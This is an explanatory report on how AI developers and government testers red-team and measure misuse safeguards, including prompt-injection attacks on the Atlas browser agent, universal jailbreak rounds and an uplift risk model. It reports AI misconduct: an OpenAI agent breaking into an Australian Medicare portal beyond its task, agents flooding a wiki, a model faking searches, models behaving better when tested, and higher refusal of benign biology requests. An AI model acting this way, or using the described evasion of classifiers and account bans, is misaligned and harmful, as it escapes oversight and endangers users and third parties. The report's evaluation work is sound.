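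OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company searches for attacks on Atlas, a web browser in which an AI agent can click, type and send email for the user. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or message for the agent to follow. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train a language model to find these attacks, rewarding it when they succeeded. The attacking model could try a draft in a simulator, receive the agent's full reasoning and actions, and revise the attack before committing to it. OpenAI hides that reasoning from outside users, which gives its own attacking model an advantage over attackers outside the company.

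One attack it found was an email with hidden instructions to resign. When the user later asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and sent the chief executive a resignation letter instead. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent to resist such attacks, strengthened the safeguards around it and released the update to all Atlas users.

The repair involved several parts of the product. OpenAI says that successful attacks can also reveal weaknesses in its monitoring, in the safety instructions it gives the model and in other system-level safeguards. The product also asks users to confirm some actions, such as purchases. A developer with access to all of these can switch one off and see how many more attacks succeed. OpenAI has not published such a comparison for Atlas. It is also well placed to measure the speed and effect of its repairs, but it has not said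 how long this one took or how often attacks succeeded before and after it, so the public cannot verify its claim that the process is fast.

### Replaying real conversations

Developers can also use old conversations to predict how a new model will behave. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested this at OpenAI with about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. The method has a few simple steps:

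- Take a random sample of conversations with the current model, remove identifying details, and cut each one off after a message from the user.
- Have the unreleased model write the next reply.
- Use another model to grade the replies for known kinds of misbehaviour, and look through them for new kinds.
- Treat the share of bad replies as a forecast, and repeat the same measurement on real traffic after release.

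The researchers tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including sexual content and lying to the user about using a tool. They compared the replay method's forecasts with those from OpenAI's usual test of difficult prompts, for the kinds that became at least 1.5 times more or less common after release. Where both methods applied, the replay method predicted the direction of change correctly 92% of the time, and the usual test did so 54% of the time, little better than chance.

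Forecasting exact rates was harder. For GPT-5.4, the team finalised its forecasts before looking at results from real use, though it had improved the method after the model's release. Overall, the replay method did about as well as assuming no change from the previous model. It did better when behaviour changed a lot, which is when a forecast is most useful.

Williams and colleagues' predictions were furthest off for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as many. They attribute most of this error to differences between the test set-up and the live product. When they had GPT-5.4 answer its own users' prompts in the test set-up, the results still didn't match what it did in production. They estimate that without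 these differences, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. Even a developer can misjudge its own product if it tests the model in a slightly different set-up.

Replaying real conversations also makes a test harder to recognise, which matters because models may behave better when they detect a test. A second model, asked to tell tests from real use, classified at least 98.9% of the transcripts in every group of conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and a similar share of replayed ones. A government tester who writes prompts from scratch is likely to produce tests that models can recognise.

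Agents that use tools are harder to replay. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict, so the researchers had another model imitate the tools' responses. They tested this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. When the imitating model had no extra materials, a model trying to pick out the real session chose wrongly 11.6% of the time. That rose to 49.5%, about the same as guessing, when the imitating model had the original transcript, the code as it stood that day, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. Outsiders normally have none of these.

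OpenAI acknowledges that outside evaluators generally can't get evidence from real usage, because user conversations are private. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the exercise with 100,000 WildChat conversations per model. Forecasts from WildChat were wrong by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's recent data. In 64% of comparisons, they were right about which of two models would behave better. These forecasts are accurate enough for a rough warning, and any government tester with access to an unreleased model could make them. But WildChat dates from 2023 and 2024 and contains chats rather than agents' work, so it will get less useful as people use AI differently.

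This evidence is of little use for judging the rarest dangers. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations probably won't appear in a sample of one million. The study also concentrated on how the model behaves with ordinary users, and a patient attacker may not behave like any of them. Expert red-teaming is still more informative about catastrophic misuse.

The sample also leaves out much of what OpenAI's customers do. Williams and colleagues included only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They excluded temporary chats, conversations with file attachments, ChatGPT Enterprise accounts, and the API, through which other companies build products on the model. Developers also offer some customers contracts under which they retain none of the traffic. Someone planning serious misuse has good reason to prefer the services with the fewest records.

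### The Medicare breach

Records are of little use if nobody reads them. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government portal that publishes statistics about Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in parliament. OpenAI had asked the agent, an internal one without the usual safeguards of a public product, to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from another health agency, it got the Medicare server to carry out its instructions without a password. It read parts of program files and settings, and wrote a small test file to the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

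The breach happened on 18 June US time, early on 19 June in Australia. OpenAI's security team had documented it by 12 August, after a review of billions of past agent runs. The company told the Australian government on 10 September, 12 weeks after the breach, by emailing an address for public tip-offs. Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, first saw the email about 36 hours later.

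Australian government systems failed to detect the intrusion, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the investigation would examine why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at a parliamentary hearing in October that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the company's email. On this evidence, only OpenAI had records likely to reveal the breach, and the company took almost eight weeks to find it in them. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that OpenAI learned of the Australian breaches only because it was reviewing past training incidents after its agents had hacked the AI company Hugging Face.

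OpenAI is now searching its records back to November 2025. By October it had notified more than 100 organisations of incidents. Information Age reports that the search covers about 50 petabytes of data, uses around 7,000 dedicated processors and costs more than $500,000 a day. Monitoring agents after the fact can therefore cost far more than running a linear probe on a chatbot, and a developer under commercial pressure may be tempted to put it off.

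Outsiders can sometimes find traces of an incident on their own. In September 2026, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a nearly abandoned German wiki for software developers. They were able to rebuild deleted pages because the wiki's edit history was public. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI then admitted it had not publicly disclosed the episode and promised a framework for reporting such behaviour. Government servers usually don't keep a public history, and a private conversation with a chatbot leaves no trace outside the company and the user's own account.

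### Checking a developer's figures

At the October hearing, Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, said of similar breaches in Australia, "We haven't found anything like this, and we have looked." He may well be right, but an outsider would need to know which records Anthropic searched, how far back they went, and how reliably the search finds known incidents to judge the claim.

To interpret rates, an outsider would also need the total traffic for each product, the share of it that the developer excluded or never kept, and the dates on which the developer changed a threshold or rule. A refusal rate of 0.05% means little if the developer loosened the filter the following week. Separate counts of bans for dangerous misuse and for breaking regional rules would make the 11.4 million figure far more useful, and publishing them would reveal nothing about individual users.

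False alarms are fairly easy to check. Independent reviewers could read and label a few hundred randomly chosen flags, with names removed. They might have to do this on the developer's premises, or through the kind of confidential evaluation that CAISI is exploring with OpenMined.

Misuse that the classifier misses is much harder to measure. If reviewers read 3,000 random unflagged conversations and found nothing harmful, they could be 95% confident only that the harmful share is below about 0.1%, which in the invented example would still allow 10,000 harmful conversations a day. They would do better to sample more heavily from conversations that nearly triggered the classifier and then correct for the uneven sampling, as Williams and colleagues suggest for rare failures. To do this, they would need the classifier's scores as well as its decisions.

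Comparing two independent detection methods can also give a rough estimate of how many offenders both missed. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that automated systems find 600 offenders and human investigators find 300, with 100 people on both lists. The automated systems caught a third of the people the investigators found, so their 600 may be about a third of all offenders, which would make the total about 1,800. The company would then have found 800 and missed about 1,000. If the most skilled offenders evade both methods, the true number is higher. Anthropic used automated safeguards and investigators to find the 832 hackers, so it could publish how many of them both methods found.

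With the company's permission but without warning its monitoring staff, government testers could also send harmful requests from ordinary-looking accounts. They could later request the records of those accounts to measure the detection rate in the live product and how long the staff took to respond. For forecasts like those of Williams and colleagues, the developer could give a government tester its predictions and grading instructions before release. After release, the tester could check the grades on a sample of conversations, so that the company would not be the only one judging its predictions.

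## How do the two sides test and repair a safeguard together?

To improve a safeguard, a developer and government testers work in a loop. They agree on what the safeguard must prevent, and the developer hands over the safeguard and its documentation. The testers attack it and score the results, the developer repairs the flaws they report, and the testers attack again. Almost all public information about this loop comes from the developers' accounts of their 2025 work with UK AISI and CAISI, and from OpenAI's 2026 system cards. The AI Security Institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that Anthropic and OpenAI gave the institute in-depth access, including non-public tools and safeguard details, but it gives no count of flaws or repairs.

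### Deciding what counts as a failure

In February 2025 UK AISI published a method for the whole process. The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* asks developers to take five steps:

1. State what the safeguards must achieve, against which attackers and on what assumptions.
2. List the safeguards. Some stop a user from getting harmful behaviour out of the system, some keep dangerous people from using it at all, and some keep the other safeguards effective over time.
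3. Gather evidence that they work, through red-teaming, fixed sets of test questions or automated attacks. Outsiders should either collect some of this evidence or assess it.
4. Plan regular retests, because people keep inventing new jailbreaks.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan justify the original claim, let outsiders criticise the reasoning, and publish a version of it, redacted if necessary.

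The first step is to state what the safeguard should prevent, because nobody can test it otherwise. UK AISI wants the developer to turn its usage policy, which is a rule for customers, into a claim about the safeguards that testers can try to disprove. For example, a ban on malicious cyber attacks becomes the claim that the safeguards prevent users from using the model for such attacks. The testers also need to know which answers count as failures, since some information, such as a general account of how computer viruses spread, is in any textbook. Anthropic therefore gave both institutes its specific prohibited requests and the criteria for judging answers to them. OpenAI gave UK AISI its internal guidance on biological misuse.

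In both cases the company had written the rules, so a dangerous answer that its policy permits would not count as a jailbreak. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) describes the target as biological misuse "as defined by OpenAI's policies". For the nuclear classifier, the weapons agency wrote the list of warning signs instead. Government testers can criticise a policy as well as attack the filter that enforces it. Anthropic credits the two institutes with testing its assumptions about evidence, monitoring and rapid response, but doesn't say whether it changed its list of prohibited requests.

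The testers mainly looked for universal jailbreaks. In the July 2026 system card for its GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI explains that these matter so much for hacking because useful help with an attack takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model. If a trick gets each request past the filter 90% of the time and a single block ends the attempt, the chance of getting 100 requests through is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000. A universal jailbreak that always works removes this obstacle.

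OpenAI says the effort an attack takes rises exponentially if every exchange needs its own jailbreak. That is true only if a blocked attacker can't try again. One who can will need about 111 requests on average to get 100 through, which is hardly a deterrent. Deterrence therefore depends largely on whether the company notices and bans people who keep getting blocked.

### What the testers received

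Anthropic gave CAISI and UK AISI several early versions of its Constitutional Classifiers and supplied new ones as it improved them. The institutes tested them on models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, before and after deployment. They also received models at every level of protection, from none to the full set, so they could develop an attack on an unprotected model and then adapt it to one defence after another. Anthropic also shared documents on the safeguards' design and known weaknesses, which helped the testers decide where to look.

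The most useful item may have been the live classifier scores. A customer who sends a forbidden request learns only that the system blocked it, while a tester who can see the score also learns whether changing the request helped. As a hypothetical example, if the filter blocks anything above 0.50 and a change lowers the score from 0.98 to 0.80, the attack has still failed, but the tester knows to continue in that direction.

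OpenAI gave UK AISI helpful-only models, which have some of their guardrails removed, and prototypes of its safeguards. It also let the testers read the chain of thought of its safety monitors, which is the written reasoning a monitor uses to decide whether a conversation breaks the rules. The testers could also ask for selected protections to be switched off, because when an attack fails against several layers at once, a tester can't tell which one stopped it, and a weak filter may go unnoticed behind a strong one. OpenAI also disabled its system for banning accounts so that the testers could keep attacking after being detected.

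### Attacks and scores

The testers found prompt injections, in which text misled Anthropic's classifiers themselves, and several ways to disguise forbidden requests and answers so that the classifiers didn't recognise them. They also built an automated system that improves a weak jailbreak in stages, and it produced an effective universal jailbreak. Anthropic also runs public bug bounties, which pay anyone who reports a flaw. It says the bounties bring in many varied reports, while specialist teams are better at subtle attacks that require deep technical knowledge.

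UK AISI combined manual and automated attacks on OpenAI's safeguards and found universal jailbreaks that worked against the monitors. It also found gaps in how OpenAI had configured the product that could let harmful material in or out without triggering moderation. Testing the model or the classifier alone would probably have missed these gaps, since each may work correctly on every message it receives.

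An attack that gets past the filter can still produce poor answers, because the disguise may make the model worse at the task. Testers therefore have to score both how many forbidden requests an attack unlocks and how good the answers are. Anthropic says the helpful-only models made the measurement of answer quality more precise, since they show what an unhindered answer looks like.

OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the three GPT-5.6 models, are an example of such scoring. The company used the equivalent of over 700,000 hours on one A100 chip, or about 80 years, to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. It then ran the best one on CyberGym, a benchmark of cybersecurity tasks.

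| Condition | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| No jailbreak | 83.6% |
| Jailbreak, with blocking turned off | 83.0% |
| Jailbreak, with the original safeguards on | 10.0% |
| Jailbreak, after repairs | 0% |

The attack was strong because the jailbreak barely reduced the model's ability. The original safeguards stopped about seven in eight of the tasks the model could otherwise have completed. Readers need the 83.0% figure to tell whether the low success rate came from good filters or a clumsy attack.

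Fixed test sets are cheaper, and a developer can rerun them after every repair. On a set of deliberately difficult examples, OpenAI's monitoring system caught 94.8% of the risky biology cases and 80.6% of the risky cybersecurity cases. These rates help show whether a new version is worse than the last, but they are a poor guide to how the system would perform against a determined attacker, who will look for the cases it misses and build on them.

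### Reports and repairs

From May to August 2025, UK AISI and OpenAI worked through more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 during those months, but the two sides did not tie the work to either launch. The teams met about once a week, and OpenAI built special test configurations in response to UK AISI's findings. Xander Davies, who leads the institute's red team, described the exchange to The New York Times: "They try to fix it, report something back to us."

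OpenAI's repairs included changes to the product's engineering, changes to how it enforced its policies, and extra training for its classifiers. It also used the universal jailbreaks from UK AISI as a test set for improving its monitors. Such a test set helps developers check whether a later change has reintroduced an old vulnerability.

OpenAI doesn't say how many of the reports described universal jailbreaks, how serious each was, or how long the repairs took. A dozen reports in three or four months could mean that the testers were thorough or that the safeguards were weak. UK AISI was also one of several groups looking for flaws, since OpenAI's other tests of its biological safeguards included more than 5,000 hours in three campaigns. OpenAI doesn't say how many of the reported flaws the other groups had missed.

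At Anthropic, one report led to a much larger repair. Government testers had developed a universal jailbreak that encoded harmful exchanges in a form the classifiers missed. Anthropic restructured its safeguard architecture to deal with the whole class of weakness rather than patching the one exploit. It hasn't said what it rebuilt, but its later switch to classifiers that read question and answer together is an example of such a change. Only Anthropic had the real traffic needed to check whether a new design blocked more innocent customers or cost too much to run.

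### Two flaws in ChatGPT Agent

In July 2025, CAISI worked with OpenAI on the security of ChatGPT Agent's users, not on what the model would tell them. ChatGPT Agent carries out tasks on a computer for its user, including on websites where the user has logged in. Early access helped CAISI's team understand the system's architecture, and the team later attacked the released version.

CAISI found two new traditional software vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent. At first it thought OpenAI's other security measures would prevent an attacker from exploiting them. It then combined them with agent hijacking, in which an attacker gets an AI agent to follow the attacker's instructions instead of the user's. The combined attack got past several AI-based protections and worked about half the time. Under certain conditions, it could have let a sophisticated attacker remotely control the computer systems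 the agent could reach in that session and impersonate the user on other websites. CAISI, which had used ChatGPT Agent itself to help find the flaws, reported them immediately, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day.

A conventional security team might have dismissed the two flaws as harmless, and a team that knew only about language models might never have found them. OpenAI had done its own testing, and CAISI still found something serious. Microsoft left this sort of evidence out of its case for joint testing. A private firm can also combine experts in cybersecurity and AI agents, so the finding doesn't prove that the team had to come from a government.

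The quick repair is impressive, but the flaws were in a product that people were already using. OpenAI doesn't say how long the flaws had been there or whether it looked for signs that anyone else had exploited them.

### Attacking the repaired version

Testers have to attack a repaired safeguard again to show that the repair works, and such retests have had mixed results. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, UK AISI found a universal jailbreak that produced forbidden answers to every malicious cyber query OpenAI had supplied, including in long tasks where the model acts as an agent. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but UK AISI could not verify that the final ones worked, because the version OpenAI provided had a configuration problem.

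Other outside red teams also attacked GPT-5.5, and OpenAI reports that the launch version blocked every serious cyber jailbreak from their campaigns that OpenAI had verified. That is reassuring about those attacks, but it can't replace a retest by the people who broke the earlier version.

OpenAI and UK AISI went through several rounds of testing on GPT-5.6, and UK AISI found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round. Some worked throughout long agent tasks, such as discovering vulnerabilities and developing exploits. The jailbreaks did not appear to reduce the model's performance on public hacking benchmarks. By launch, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and mitigate the specific jailbreaks UK AISI had reported, but UK AISI expected more red-teaming to find similar ones. This suggests that OpenAI had addressed individual jailbreaks without removing the underlying weakness.

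OpenAI retested old attacks more systematically before it released GPT-6 Astra, the first model it has rated "Critical" for cyber capability, in September 2026. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes tests to make sure that the company's safeguards still covered every jailbreak from earlier testing. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), neither previously reported cyber jailbreaks nor systematic variations on known attacks produced qualifying exploits on ExploitBench. The variations are the more demanding test, because a filter trained to recognise one attack can miss a similar one.

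Searches for new methods found further jailbreaks that got Astra to help with exploit development, and OpenAI added mitigations for them. Four private red-teaming organisations found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria. Four private organisations did report findings for GPT-5.6, but they could read the safety monitor's reasoning. For Astra, OpenAI mentions only feedback on blocking decisions at different stages, so some of the apparent improvement may come from giving testers less information.

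The card's section on safeguards reports no round of jailbreak testing by UK AISI. A retest by UK AISI would have been the most informative because it had already jailbroken GPT-5.6. UK AISI did publish an evaluation of Astra on 28 September, but it measured how often the model carries out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations, not how well the safeguards hold up against a malicious user.

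### How long it takes to find a jailbreak

UK AISI often measures a safeguard's strength by how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two models released six months apart and finds that the newer one took 40 times as much effort to jailbreak for certain categories of malicious request. The British government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, describes this as a rise from minutes to several hours. UK AISI also says that safeguards vary in effectiveness between models, and that it has found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested.

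The figures for 2026 are less encouraging. UK AISI needed six hours of expert work to find the universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5. Three months later, its jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 "were often developed within hours", although OpenAI had since added classifiers that read the model's internal activations. These times are too imprecise to show whether the safeguards became somewhat stronger or weaker, but they rule out another increase as large as the earlier one, which would have brought the time to about ten days. Neither OpenAI's *Path to Astra* nor the safeguards section of Astra's system card gives a comparable time from UK AISI.

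A single number per model can also mislead. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by UK AISI's red-team lead, reported that one model took about five hours to jailbreak for a narrow category of biological misuse but about ten minutes for other harmful categories. The speaker attributed the improvement in safeguards to companies' effort and investment, for example in separate classifiers, rather than to the models' growing ability. So the long times probably apply only to the few kinds of misuse that a company has worked to defend against, and customers shouldn't assume the rest of the product is as well protected.

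The time a team takes to find a jailbreak also depends on luck. On the simplifying assumption that the chance of success is the same in every hour, a single result of six hours is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true average anywhere from 1.6 to about 240 hours. A difference between six hours for one model and three for another would therefore not show that either safeguard was stronger. The 40-fold gap is harder to attribute to luck, since two equally strong safeguards would produce a gap that large in favour of the newer model only about 1 time in 41. The figures are more reliable than this if UK AISI based them on several attempts.

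### Is a safeguard that is harder to break also safer?

UK AISI's testers worked under conditions that no real attacker has. They could read the monitors' reasoning and see details of the design, and OpenAI did not ban them. The six hours they took therefore doesn't measure how long a criminal would need, and is probably an underestimate. OpenAI reports that, towards the end of the 2025 work, a universal attack on the full set of safeguards required sophisticated techniques and triggered many moderation flags during its development. Someone developing such an attack on an ordinary account would probably be banned before finishing it.

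That is a good reply for one person with one account, but it is weaker against a group. If a hypothetical company bans an account after 20 flags and an attack takes 1,000 flags to develop, the attackers need 50 accounts. OpenAI's threat model for Astra includes people who spread a harmful job over several accounts. A finished universal jailbreak is also easy to copy, and the second person to use it needs neither the hours nor the flags. The time to a jailbreak therefore measures only the effort of whoever finds it first. After that, users depend on how quickly the developer notices and repairs the hole, so OpenAI's round-the-clock response programme matters as much as the strength of the filter.

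The hours needed to break a safeguard also depend on the attackers' skill. UK AISI's specialists have worked on OpenAI's safeguards since May 2025, and a newcomer might need months to do what they can do in an afternoon. This matters less when the same team tests two models, because its skill affects both results, but the team also gets better with practice. If a newer model takes longer to break, the safeguard has probably improved by more than the figures show. If it takes about the same time, as GPT-5.6 did, the safeguard may still have improved a little.

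Automation is a bigger problem for this measure. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. When a program does the searching, the effort behind an attack depends more on computing power and the number of requests and flags it takes to succeed than on expert hours. UK AISI and the developers could publish those numbers, which would stay useful for longer, beside the hours.

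Fixing the flaws that testers have found doesn't show how many remain. Developers can partly address this by repairing a whole class of weakness, as Anthropic did, or by testing variations on old attacks, as OpenAI did with Astra. If each round of testing takes the same team longer than the last, the remaining flaws are probably fewer or harder to find. OpenAI's description of the 2025 testing fits that pattern, but its description of GPT-5.6 doesn't, because testers found universal jailbreaks in every round and UK AISI expected more. The hours spent on each round would be better evidence than either description, and publishing them would help attackers very little.

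A developer can also make a system harder to break by having it refuse more requests of every kind. SecureBio, an outside evaluator, tested the biological safeguards of Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol with requests it had sorted into harmful and benign. Astra refused 82.9% of the harmful requests, compared with 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 4.7% of the benign ones, compared with 1%. The extra refusals may be justified for a model this capable, but they make a biologist with a legitimate question almost five times as likely to get no answer, and measuring how long a jailbreak takes would not detect that.

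Finally, breaking a model's safeguards becomes more valuable as models become more capable. Six hours of expert work gains an attacker little if it unlocks a model that writes weak exploits, but a lot if the model can find unknown flaws in well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI says Astra can do this with the right tools and access. A new product can therefore be harder to jailbreak than the last one and still be more dangerous. To judge that, a tester has to turn hours of effort into an estimate of harm, a problem that UK AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* addresses.

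## How are test results and usage data combined into an estimate of risk?

A red-team result shows how hard it is to get past a safeguard. The risk also depends on how many people would try, how long they would keep trying, what they could do without AI, and how much harm they would cause if they succeeded. UK AISI's six hours of expert work on GPT-5.5 doesn't measure any of these other factors. Needing six hours might deter someone acting on impulse, but it would hardly matter to someone prepared to spend months on a weapon.

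In May 2025 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) helped publish a method for turning such results into a risk estimate. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) describes a hypothetical developer whose chatbot could help a novice cause large-scale harm. It presents a safety case for the chatbot, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system's risk is acceptably low in a stated use. Red-teamers estimate the effort needed to evade the safeguards, an "uplift model" converts that effort into expected harm, and the developer repeats the exercise after release. AISI wants developers to be able to set thresholds for these measurements, so that outsiders can see why a company released a model or held it back.

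### From effort to expected harm

The attacker in this safety case is a novice working alone, with little relevant experience and a budget of less than $30,000. Clymer and colleagues count a project as a misuse attempt only if the novice spends more than two weeks on it. Specialists in the threat write a set of harmful requests covering the stages of such a project, and red-teamers try to get the chatbot to answer them. Graders score each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the chatbot without safeguards). For each red-teamer, the developer then plots a curve of requests answered against time spent.

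The developer switches off account bans during the test, as OpenAI did for UK AISI. It tells red-teamers when it would have banned them, and adds the time a real attacker would need to get a new account to the time they spent. A separate team measures how long getting a new account takes by trying to get past the company's identity checks. Experts then adjust that figure to account for illegal methods, which the team can't use.

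The uplift model needs the following quantities:

- *a*, the number of attempts a year, and *D*, the expected damage from a successful one, for example in deaths.
- *f(t)*, the distribution of the time *t* that attackers are willing to spend.
- *p₀(t)*, the chance of success after time *t* without the chatbot, and *p₁(t)*, the chance with an unguarded chatbot.
- *Q*, the number of harmful requests a novice makes per day to an unguarded chatbot.
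- *E(r)*, the total time needed to evade the safeguards for *r* requests.

If *p₂(t)* is the chance of success with the safeguarded chatbot, the expected harm each year is

R(no chatbot) = a × D × ∫ p₀(t) f(t) dt

R(safeguarded chatbot) = a × D × ∫ p₂(t) f(t) dt

and the uplift is the second figure minus the first. (The paper prints the unguarded chatbot's curve in the first formula, evidently by mistake.) The safeguards enter through one more equation:

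p₂(r/Q + E(r)) = p₁(r/Q).

With safeguards in place, a novice who would have needed *r/Q* days to make *r* requests needs *E(r)* more days to get equally far. In this model safeguards slow an attack without ever making it impossible, so more attackers give up before they succeed. Of these quantities, the red team measures only *E(r)*. Capability tests help experts estimate *p₁* and *Q*, and experts rely on judgement for the rest.

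### An example with 200 flags

Suppose 20 people a year attempt an attack that would kill 1,000 people, and each gives up after 100 days. Without AI, each has a 0.1% chance of success. With an unguarded chatbot, the chance rises steadily to 1% on day 100. With account bans switched off, testers spend ten days building a universal jailbreak and trigger 200 flags in the process. The finished jailbreak triggers no further flags. An attacker needs five days to replace a banned account.

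The effect of the bans depends on how often a flag leads to one. If each flag has a 5% chance of leading to a ban, an account lasts 20 flags on average, so the attacker loses about ten accounts and takes 50 days to replace them. The chance that a single account survives all 200 flags is 0.95²⁰⁰, or about 0.004%. If the chance per flag is only 0.5%, the attacker loses about one account, and the original account has about a 37% chance of surviving.

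| Scenario | Days lost to safeguards | Days left for the project | Chance of success | Expected deaths a year | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | – | 100 | 0.1% | 20 | – |
| No safeguards | 0 | 100 | 1% | 200 | 180 |
| Safeguards, 5% chance of a ban | 60 | 40 | 0.4% | 80 | 60 |
| Safeguards, 0.5% chance of a ban | 15 | 85 | 0.85% | 170 | 150 |

The same red-team result could therefore come from safeguards that remove two-thirds of the uplift or only a sixth. The testers can't tell which is true, because nobody was banning them. The developer can look up its ban rate, but without the testers' figure of 200, it doesn't know how many flags an attack involves.

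A large increase in the time an expert needs to jailbreak a model can, by itself, reduce the estimated risk only slightly. The AI Security Institute reported a 40-fold gap in jailbreaking effort. If that were a rise from ten minutes to just under seven hours, an attacker in this example would lose about one working day in 100, and without bans the expected deaths would fall from 200 to about 198. A novice would take longer than an expert, so the real effect would be larger, but still far less than 40-fold.

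The developer needs the ban rate for accounts that behave like the testers' accounts. Dividing all bans by all flags would give a low rate even if the developer removes real attackers quickly, because nearly all flags on ordinary traffic are false alarms that it rightly ignores.

### Weak points in the calculation

The survival figures assume that every flag on every account carries the same risk of a ban. Suppose nine accounts in ten face a 5.5% chance per flag, while the tenth, perhaps on a service with little monitoring, faces 0.5%. The average is still 5%, but the chance of surviving 200 flags rises from about 1 in 28,500 to about 1 in 27. Rules that take account of a user's record lower that chance. Clymer and colleagues' imaginary developer suspends a suspicious account, then warns the user, then bans them, so few accounts would reach 200 flags. But if staff review flags once a day,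 someone who triggers all 200 in an afternoon finishes the jailbreak before losing an account.

Red-teamers are imperfect stand-ins for attackers. They are better at jailbreaking than most novices, so their times probably lead to overestimates of risk. Their flag counts may lead to underestimates, because people who can't be banned have little reason to be discreet. If a careful attacker could build the same jailbreak in ten days with 50 flags, the uplift at the 5% ban rate would be 135 deaths a year instead of 60. Clymer and colleagues try to prevent this by giving red-teamers a time penalty for each ban they would have received and by paying them to evade the monitoring as well as the refusals. That should help with novices. But in discussing biology safeguards for its Fable 5 model, Anthropic warns that sophisticated actors make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research, and such people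 may trigger very few flags.

An attacker with a ready supply of stolen accounts may also be able to replace a banned one almost immediately, rather than in five days. The uplift in the example then rises to 160 whatever the ban rate. Accounts that can use a model without the blocking classifiers are especially valuable to a thief. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, says that some customers with legitimate needs have this exemption. One life sciences company can have up to 10,000 exemptions, and a few hundred other users have them, not counting government users with security clearances. Anthropic vets these customers, monitors their use and pays outside firms to look for leaked access keys. It considers an attack through such an account unlikely, though not implausible.

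The number of attackers is mostly a guess. If 200 people a year made an attempt instead of 20, the uplift would be ten times as large. The model keeps the number of attempts fixed, although a capable chatbot might lead more people to try. It also assumes that attackers never give up on the chatbot and go back to a search engine. If the safeguards take up 95 of their 100 days, the formula therefore gives a 0.05% chance of success, which is lower than with no chatbot at all.

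Developers' records of misuse help only to a limited extent with these guesses. Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* describes five cases from 2026 of research that could have helped someone develop such weapons. Nobody can tell from five published cases how many attackers there are, or whether a banned user's project would have succeeded. Catastrophes are too rare to correct the estimate. If three years passed without one, the true average could still be as high as one a year at 95% confidence.

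Clymer and colleagues describe their model as a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, but argue that an uncertain model is generally more helpful than none. They suggest choosing cautious values, but warn that too much caution would produce false alarms and burden companies needlessly. The model is probably most useful for comparing safeguards, because the number of attackers and the damage per attack cancel out when calculating the share of uplift each safeguard removes. The two-thirds and the sixth in the example therefore don't depend on guesses about either, though they still depend on how long attackers persist and how their chances of success grow with time.

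### Updating the estimate after release

An estimate made before release can quickly become badly wrong. If someone posted the finished jailbreak online, the uplift in the example would return to 180 until the developer blocked that jailbreak.

Clymer and colleagues describe a developer that keeps the red team working as long as the model is in use. The team can search the internet for jailbreaks and buy them on black markets with a novice's budget. The developer feeds the results into the uplift model. If the risk is forecast to exceed the threshold, the developer has one month to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access.

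The researchers simulated the sudden appearance of a universal jailbreak to see whether a month is fast enough. With their example settings, risk took three months to cross the threshold, because novices were still working through long projects. They acknowledge that the one-month period is arbitrary and that the argument doesn't cover harms that take only a few days or a few requests. The argument therefore suits biological weapons better than hacking, where an AI agent may complete hundreds of exchanges in hours.

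Most updates to the risk estimate in this safety case come from people paid to attack the system. From records of real use, the developer mainly takes the jailbreaks that classifiers catch and uses them to retrain its defences every 24 hours. Developers could also use their records to recalculate the ban rate each month, check how long confirmed offenders' accounts had lasted, and see whether people were still using jailbreaks the company thought it had fixed.

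### What developers have published

Anthropic's February report seems to come closest to this method, in its chapter on known types of chemical and biological weapons. It starts from a similar premise, that a non-expert would need months and dozens of queries, although Anthropic concedes that one session might be enough to produce a useful plan. It then combines evidence from several places:

- A bug bounty pays up to $45,000 for a new universal jailbreak and has averaged more than 100 active hackers a month.
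- Outside red teams also attack the classifiers.
- Contractors search the dark web for jailbreaks and for markets that sell them.

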